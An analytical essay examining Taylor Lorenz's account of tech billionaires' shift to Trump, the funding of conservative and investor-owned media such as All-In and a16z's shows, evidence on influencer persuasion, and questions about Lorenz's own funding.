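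Votes are a better guide to everyone else. Kamala Harris won about 80% of the vote in San Francisco and about 68% in Santa Clara County, which includes much of Silicon Valley. Trump gained roughly three points in each place from 2020, about as much as he did nationally. Most voters there don't work in technology, so we can't tell from these results how the industry voted, but they show no local surge toward Trump. Isaac's "contingent" fits these numbers much better than Lorenz's "broader tech world", at least for party politics. Her point about defense and surveillance work could still be true, since a company can take military contracts whatever its employees' politics.

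### Competing explanations

Any explanation of the turn therefore has to account for why some wealthy people moved right and most of their neighbors didn't. The financial explanation, that rising interest rates and Biden's regulators made it harder to cash out of startups, doesn't easily explain this difference, since Ron Conway and Reed Hastings faced the same interest rates and backed Harris. The economist Paul Krugman also doubts the part about regulators. In *Enshittification and the Bitterness of Billionaire Bros*, he asked whether Biden had mishandled the industry by starting to regulate it and answered, "I don't think so." His subtitle, "Hell hath no fury like a tech god scorned", suggests that he would instead point to the billionaires' resentment.

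Wounded pride is also central to the explanation based on press coverage. Longreads' *Inside the Broletariat Revolution* (2024), which summarizes a Business Insider article by Zoë Bernard, mocked billionaires who couldn't bear to lose the praise they had enjoyed as visionaries for more than a decade. Lorenz's story about liberals who felt betrayed by Facebook is similar but more sympathetic, because in it the executives are reacting to a real change. But it is hard to test, because nearly every famous person in technology received worse coverage after 2016, and many remained Democrats.

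Some of these politics also predate both Biden's presidency and the backlash. Thiel and Sacks published *The Diversity Myth*, an attack on multiculturalism at Stanford, in 1995. The book suggests that their conservatism is not new, though Sacks's support for Hillary Clinton in 2016 complicates this. Critics on the left tend to describe a decline from earlier ideals instead. The New Republic's *How the Tech World Turned Evil* begins with counterculture idealists who became greedy monopolists, and Krugman introduced *Gilded Rage* (2025), his interview with the journalist Jacob Silverman, as an account of how Silicon Valley went "from libertarian to authoritarian". These accounts understate how conservative a few of the idealists already were.

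Most plausibly, money and regulation explain the timing of the turn, while older convictions and personal grievances help explain why Andreessen and Sacks moved right and Conway did not. Lorenz's own explanation is financial.

### Whether accelerationists got what they wanted

Trump gave accelerationists an early victory by revoking Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office. He had already chosen Sacks as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Within months, some observers thought he was no longer delivering what accelerationists wanted. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* called him a "decel", the movement's own insult for someone who slows technology down. The charge has some basis. Trump announced steep tariffs in April 2025, and that September he imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which technology companies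 use to hire skilled foreigners. His administration also cut scientific research grants.

Hart-Landsberg (2026), in *Tech billionaires, the AI threat and resistance*, argued the opposite from a socialist perspective. He wrote that technology billionaires had won corporate tax cuts, subsidies for data centers and chipmakers, favorable trade policies and a strong AI-driven military. He also quoted an Axios report that no other cause came close to Trump's "sustained, and surging, all-in alliance" with them. Some of these gains predate the alliance, since the main subsidies for American chip factories came from a law Biden signed in 2022. On AI, though, his argument is stronger. The tariffs hurt, but Trump soon exempted computers, phones and many chips from the steepest of them.

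So the industry got much of what it wanted on AI but lost on immigration and research, where Trump or his voters wanted something else. This outcome fits Lorenz's second answer to Bednar, that Trump keeps ultimate control, better than her claim that the billionaires were controlling the presidency.

The accelerationists' larger problem may be the public. Many Americans, including Trump voters, blame data centers for their electricity bills or expect bosses to use AI to lay them off, and Talking Points Memo saw signs that Republicans running in 2026 would try to turn that anger on technology leaders. Democrats will lead the Senate from January 2027. Duran (2026), in *Will Democrats bail out the billionaires?*, noted that senators had just grilled Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, under oath, but he doubted that they would stay tough. Relatives and former aides of Chuck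 Schumer, the incoming majority leader, work at OpenAI, Nvidia, Meta and Anthropic, and Duran accused Gavin Newsom, California's governor, of a "cynical sellout pitch" to executives who had backed Trump. Duran is a committed opponent of these executives, but if he is right about Newsom, leading Democrats are still willing to listen to them despite their support for Trump.

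## Lorenz's criticism of the tech right's media, and the replies

If the accelerationists' main problem is the public, investors have good reason to want media of their own. Lorenz has written a lot about how right-wing politics reaches people who aren't looking for it. In her account, someone builds an audience with entertainment, gradually adds political messages, and can make a living from it because donors and platforms pay. She described the gradual messaging in October 2024, when the Snoopy account endorsed Trump, and wrote about the funding in a post two days after the election.

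### Theme accounts

An anonymous theme account posts about one subject, such as a cartoon or old buildings, and doesn't reveal who runs it. Molloy recalled that Lorenz's Snoopy post had mentioned architecture accounts with right-wing views, which succeeded because their owners "slowly peppered it in". Lorenz replied that many fan accounts work this way. She said some other Snoopy accounts already promoted cryptocurrency or other conservative messages.

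Other journalists had noticed the architecture accounts earlier. According to the Social Science Research Council's *How Architecture-themed Twitter Accounts Became a Magnet for White Nationalism*, Sarah Manavis wrote in the New Statesman in 2018 that they had become rallying points for white nationalists. The three accounts she named had between 28,000 and 40,000 followers each. Architecture suits this purpose because a photograph of a cathedral beside a concrete office block suggests on its own that something has gone wrong.

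The Snoopy account is a poor example of gradual persuasion because, as The Mary Sue reported, it suddenly became political. Lorenz's theory would predict the fans' anger, since the owner didn't introduce the politics gradually, but one clumsy failure doesn't show that gradual persuasion works.

Chmel and colleagues came much closer to testing it in *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025). During the 2024 campaign, they recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and used quizzes with rewards to get some of them to follow particular creators. One set of creators made mostly apolitical videos and occasionally added material on policy. A comparison group followed creators who almost never discussed politics. Following the progressive-minded creators, including the mostly apolitical ones, moved people's policy views to the left and increased their political engagement. This is good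 evidence that occasional politics inside entertainment can persuade. But the creators in the experiment leaned left, and the participants, unlike ordinary followers, had an incentive to pay attention.

Lorenz's concern about anonymity also has some support. In November 2025, after X began to show where accounts were based, Fortune (2025) reported that an Ivanka Trump fan account with more than a million followers was in Nigeria, and that one devoted to Donald Trump's press secretary, with 168,000 followers, was in Hong Kong. These accounts misled people about who was speaking, but they were political from the start.

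### Who pays conservative creators

User Mag's *Why Democrats won't build their own Joe Rogan*, published on November 7, 2024, begins at Trump's victory party, where Dana White, who runs the Ultimate Fighting Championship (UFC), thanked Joe Rogan, Theo Von, Adin Ross and other influencers from the stage. Lorenz argued that the right's lead online came mainly from money and organization. Wealthy donors fund conservative media companies as advertising for a wider agenda. The companies find and train young creators, who then appear on one another's shows.

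Most of the donors she names come from outside the technology industry. The Wilks brothers, who made their fortune in Texas oil and fracking, funded Ben Shapiro's company, The Daily Wire. The Koch network gave to Charlie Kirk's Turning Point USA. Lorenz also wrote that Benny Johnson, Tim Pool and Dave Rubin had taken fees of at least $100,000 a video from a Russian influence operation. She left out that all three said they hadn't known where the money came from.

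In the post, technology money reaches creators through two platforms. Rumble, a video site that Peter Thiel backed, began paying far-right and anti-vaccine creators hundreds of thousands of dollars in 2021, and X under Musk had paid similar sums to right-wing accounts. Lorenz also mentioned "Bari Weiss and other billionaire-backed right wing influencers" without naming the billionaires. Marc Andreessen and David Sacks had both invested in Weiss's company, The Free Press, so she left out one of the best examples of investors funding journalism. She mentioned neither Sacks's podcast, All-In, nor Andreessen Horowitz's shows. Lorenz therefore covered conservative creators in general but wrote little about media that technology investors own.

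Lorenz claimed there was "simply zero equivalent" on the left. She reasoned, sensibly, that billionaires don't want to fund leftist creators, who want higher taxes on the rich and tighter rules for corporations. She also blamed the Democratic Party, which welcomed loyal centrist creators to its events and kept out those who criticized Harris over Gaza.

"Zero" was too strong as a statement about Democrats. The mostly apolitical creators in the experiment by Chmel and colleagues were fellows of the Better Internet Initiative, and the same researchers list Planned Parenthood and the ACLU among the groups that sponsor creators. Lorenz herself reported a much bigger exception in 2025, when she investigated Chorus, a program for Democratic influencers, for Wired. Current Affairs' *How Top "Progressive" Influencers Compromised Their Independence* describes the network behind Chorus as "dark money",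 meaning political money from secret donors. By then, party leaders and large donors were openly trying to copy the right's system, according to The Week's *Democrats are on the hunt for their own Joe Rogan*. The narrower claim that creators to the left of the party lack rich patrons is easier to defend.

The argument about money doesn't fit Rogan well. Lorenz named no donor who paid for his success, and her explanation for him, the most important creator on her list, is closer to a falling-out than to donor funding. In a footnote, she pointed out that he once had Bernie Sanders and Cornel West on his show. When he endorsed Sanders in 2020, some of Sanders's supporters wanted the candidate to reject him because of Rogan's transphobic comments.

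Advertising may also explain part of the gap. A year later, Lorenz (2025) drew attention to a difference in sponsors' fees in *Right-wing influencers earn higher fees for sponsored posts than left-wing counterparts*. If conservative creators can charge more for the same advertisement, some of the right's advantage would exist even without political donors.

### Why investors build their own channels

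Media owned by technology investors and companies have a smaller, more specialized audience. Columbia Journalism Review's *Autonomous agents* describes several: All-In, hosted by four venture capitalists; The a16z Show, produced by Andreessen Horowitz; and TBPN, a daily business show that OpenAI bought in spring 2026 for more than $100 million.

Torenberg, Danco and colleagues (2025) explain Andreessen Horowitz's reasons in *What is New Media?* They compare the firm to Creative Artists Agency, a talent agency founded in 1975, when a few dozen companies controlled Hollywood. The agency helped actors and writers build careers on their own terms. They argue that founders today can get around "legacy media" in the same way, but that an unknown founder who goes viral for a day gains little that lasts. The firm therefore offers its companies an experienced staff, an existing audience and a "timeline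 takeover", which is a burst of videos, interviews, essays and posts around a product launch.

By June 2026 a16z was calling this "go-direct as a service". It reported a million followers on X, a quarter of a million newsletter subscribers and a million podcast downloads a month. The firm said founders used to depend on a few newspapers and television shows and were in serious trouble if they angered one. With its own channels, it said, it can promote as many founders as it likes "because no one can tell us no".

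Founders have a real grievance when reporters get them wrong, as Lorenz did when she misattributed the slur to Andreessen. But his firm, a16z, also boasts that its incentives align with those of the founders it funds, which makes its channels useful to founders but less reliable for customers, job applicants and voters. a16z is fairly open about this. It quotes with approval a definition of "insider media" as made by insiders for insiders, and as the opposite of journalism. It also still helps founders get into newspapers, because the right story in the right publication "can still matter a lot". Such coverage presumably matters because the newspaper has no financial stake in the company.

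Balaji Srinivasan, who quarrelled with Lorenz in 2020, has a more combative explanation. According to the summary of *Balaji on How Tech Truly Wins Media* (Srinivasan and Torenberg, 2025), the collapse of newspapers' business models led to political capture, clickbait and adversarial coverage of technology, so going direct is "no longer optional".

Newspapers did lose much of their advertising to technology companies, so their resentment is believable. But if financial failure caused the hostility, the most financially successful papers should have been the least hostile. The New York Times was profitable and gaining subscribers in 2020, when investors were angriest with it. Srinivasan could answer that a paper that depends on subscriptions has to please its subscribers, and the Times's are mostly liberal. That seems a better argument, but it blames a successful business model instead of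 a failing one, and it applies to any newsletter with paying readers, including Lorenz's.

### The May 2026 conversation

Lorenz and Srinivasan met again on one of the firm's shows. Jaffee, Srinivasan and Lorenz (2026), in *Balaji and Taylor Lorenz on AI and Media*, discussed the spread of AI-generated content and how people might verify identity and truth. The firm's page on the episode has a short description but no transcript. The description refers to "competing visions" of how media should work, some built on cryptography and decentralized networks of trust, and others on journalists, privacy and public accountability. It doesn't attribute any of these positions to either speaker, mention doxxing or identify a point of agreement, so it isn't enough to establish Lorenz's view on any of them.

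The cryptographic proposals are probably Srinivasan's. a16z's *Balaji Srinivasan* (2026), an episode published nine days earlier and subtitled "Prove Correct, Not Just Go Direct", discusses how cryptography might restore trust when anyone can generate convincing fakes. Lorenz had objected to age checks because they would end anonymity, and a system that verifies every speaker's identity could have the same effect. The two positions do not necessarily conflict, since some cryptographic methods can prove one fact about a person, such as being over 16, without revealing her name.

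The episode shows that the firm will host at least one well-known critic on its channels. But a firm employee can choose the guests and questions, and the firm decides what to publish.

### Whether these media change votes or policy

Much of the argument about influencers in 2024 relied on follower counts, which measure reach. *The Joe Rogan Effect* (Ash, Galletta and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on votes. Comparing Rogan's listeners with other people would reveal little, because young men who already lean right may be more likely to listen. The researchers instead used UFC fights, where Rogan has long been the lead commentator. When the UFC comes to a county, young men there search for and listen to Rogan more. The researchers compared how these young men voted in the next party primaries with how young women and older people in the same places voted.

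Averaged over all elections, the fights had no detectable effect, but the direction of the effect differed between elections. In 2016 and 2020, when Rogan favored Sanders, a fight narrowed the gap between young men and young women in Republican primary voting by about 1.5 percentage points, relative to the gap at other ages. In 2024, when he favored Trump, a fight widened the gap by about 2.5 points. Only about 8% of what people say on the show has a political slant, so the result supports Lorenz's idea that a little politics inside a lot of entertainment can work.

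The reversal is the best part of the study. Trump is a regular at UFC fights, so an event might win him votes without Rogan's help, but that wouldn't explain a gain for Sanders. The size of the 2024 effect is harder to accept, because it would mean that a small increase in listening changed voting this much up to two years later. After a fight, the chance that a young man listened to Rogan on a given day rose by only about half a percentage point relative to the comparison groups, and most of the increase faded after 150 days. Some of the 2024 effect may come from Trump's own link with the sport. Primary voting also can't establish that Rogan decided the general election.

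There is no comparable study of All-In or The a16z Show, but public opinion on AI suggests that they have not persuaded most people. In September 2026 an AI researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by 2030. Columbia Journalism Review reported that Sacks dismissed the warning on All-In as "all just vibes". In a Quinnipiac poll that month, 86% of respondents wanted AI companies to follow independent safety standards even if development slowed. The figure might have been higher without the podcasts.

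Such shows might influence policy without persuading the public, because officials and donors listen to them. But the same investors have more direct means of influence. Sacks had a White House job and Musk had paid for much of the campaign, so it is hard to tell what a podcast added. One case suggests it may have added little. In June 2024 Trump told the hosts of All-In that foreign students who graduate from American colleges should get green cards with their diplomas. His campaign soon narrowed the promise, and as president he imposed the new H-1B visa fee.

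### Lorenz's own independence

Like the tech investors, Lorenz reaches the public through channels she controls, and she can be as harsh about newspapers as they are. In 2021 she said she knew of no ideology among Srinivasan and similar critics "other than they hate the media", according to Media Manipulation Casebook's *What the Harassment of Journalist Taylor Lorenz Can Teach Newsrooms*. In 2024 she told Molloy that she had never wanted to work for the famous papers, and called the journalists there who had belittled her work "idiots" whose influence came entirely from their employers. She also said that journalists need personal brands, which is similar to a16z's view that people, not brands, make an idea credible.

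But Srinivasan complains that newspapers attack founders unfairly, while Lorenz complains that they abandon their own staff, especially women and minorities, when online mobs attack them. More importantly, the firm's channels promote companies in which it owns shares, while Lorenz mostly reports on people who don't want the coverage. Her Chorus investigation angered influencers on her own side of politics, though it may have pleased her readers, since many people to the left of the Democratic Party enjoy seeing its establishment embarrassed. She no longer answers to "some corporate overlord", as she put it in a phrase TheWrap quoted, but she depends on subscribers and still has to keep them happy.

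She has other income too. Passionfruit, a publication about the creator business, said in *When Pros Go Indie…* that it would pay her to write for it. In July 2025 the Omidyar Network (2025), the philanthropic organization of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, named her one of six Reporters in Residence for six months. It gives each resident a monthly stipend and travel expenses and says reporters keep full editorial control. It hasn't published what Lorenz received, but the next group was due $8,000 a month plus $2,000 for travel, according to *Reporters in Residence (Winter 2026)*.

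The residency matters because Lorenz published the Chorus investigation during it. *Did Taylor Lorenz take Dark Money?*, by the anonymous blogger M1ll0n, recounts how the streamer Steven Bonnell, known as Destiny, argued with her for more than an hour over whether her arrangement was better than the one she had exposed. It was better in one important respect, because Omidyar Network announced its residents publicly while Chorus kept its funding secret. There is also no evidence that Omidyar Network influenced her article. But an announcement on a funder's website is not the same as a disclosure beside an article, and a subscriber who read User Mag's promise of "zero institutional investors or corporate backing" would not expect her income to include money from a technology billionaire's foundation.

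The money also weakens her claim that billionaires don't fund their critics. Omidyar Network has supported more than 24 journalists through the program, and several of them, like Lorenz, write critically about the technology industry. The sums are tiny compared with what conservative donors spend, and they fund reporting rather than a network of influencers, but they come from the kind of donor she thought the left could not have.
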